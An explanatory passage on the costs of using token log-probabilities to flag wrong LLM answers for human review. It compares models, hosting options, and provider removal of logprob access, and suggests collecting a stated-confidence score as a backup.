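A team that stays on an older model because it still returns log-probabilities may have to review more answers than it would with a newer model that makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the older model gets 1,500 of 10,000 answers wrong, and its token score catches 80% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 20%. The team reads 2,900 answers and misses 300 errors. The newer model gets only 1,000 wrong, but its text-only score is worse and catches 80% of them only at a false-alarm rate of 30%. To leave the same 300 errors, this score has to catch only 70%, which it can do at a false-alarm rate of 20% if the scores follow the same bell curves. The team then reads 2,500 answers, 400 fewer than with the older model.

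Turning off a newer model's reasoning to get log-probabilities involves the same trade-off. It makes each call much cheaper, but the team has to measure how many more errors the model makes.

Moving to an open-weight model gives lasting access to token probabilities but can add a fixed cost. At an invented price of $3,000 a month, a rented server costs the same as eleven short API answers per question at about 180,000 questions a month. A hosting company that charges per token avoids the fixed cost. Either way, the team has to rewrite its prompts and repeat its tests, and any loss of accuracy adds to the review work.

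A team may have to do this at short notice if a provider withdraws access to token probabilities. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reported that requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash began failing overnight, though the code had not changed. Another user found that Gemini 2.0 Flash still worked, and a third regained access by switching to Vertex AI, which required a different login. A fourth described almost a year in which access moved back and forth between Google's two interfaces and a software update changed how to request the data.

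Changing the interface can also remove features that a substitute needs. A developer in the thread *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used* needed several answers per request, which the Responses API does not offer. Staying on the older API meant giving up the limit on output length, and therefore a firm cap on costs.

After a provider withdraws token probabilities, the old thresholds are useless because the new score has a different scale. Grading 1,000 new answers to set new thresholds takes 33 hours at two minutes each, or $1,000 at $30 an hour. Generating eleven short answers to each of those questions costs $16.50, or $561 with reasoning. If the team kept its graded questions and reference answers, a program can do much of the new grading.

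The cheapest safeguard is to collect a second score before the team needs it. Asking the model to state its confidence in every reply adds about $0.90 per 10,000 short questions, and the team can use the answers it has already graded to set a threshold for that score. It should first check that asking for confidence doesn't make the answers worse, as it did for DeepSeek-V3.2 on contest problems.
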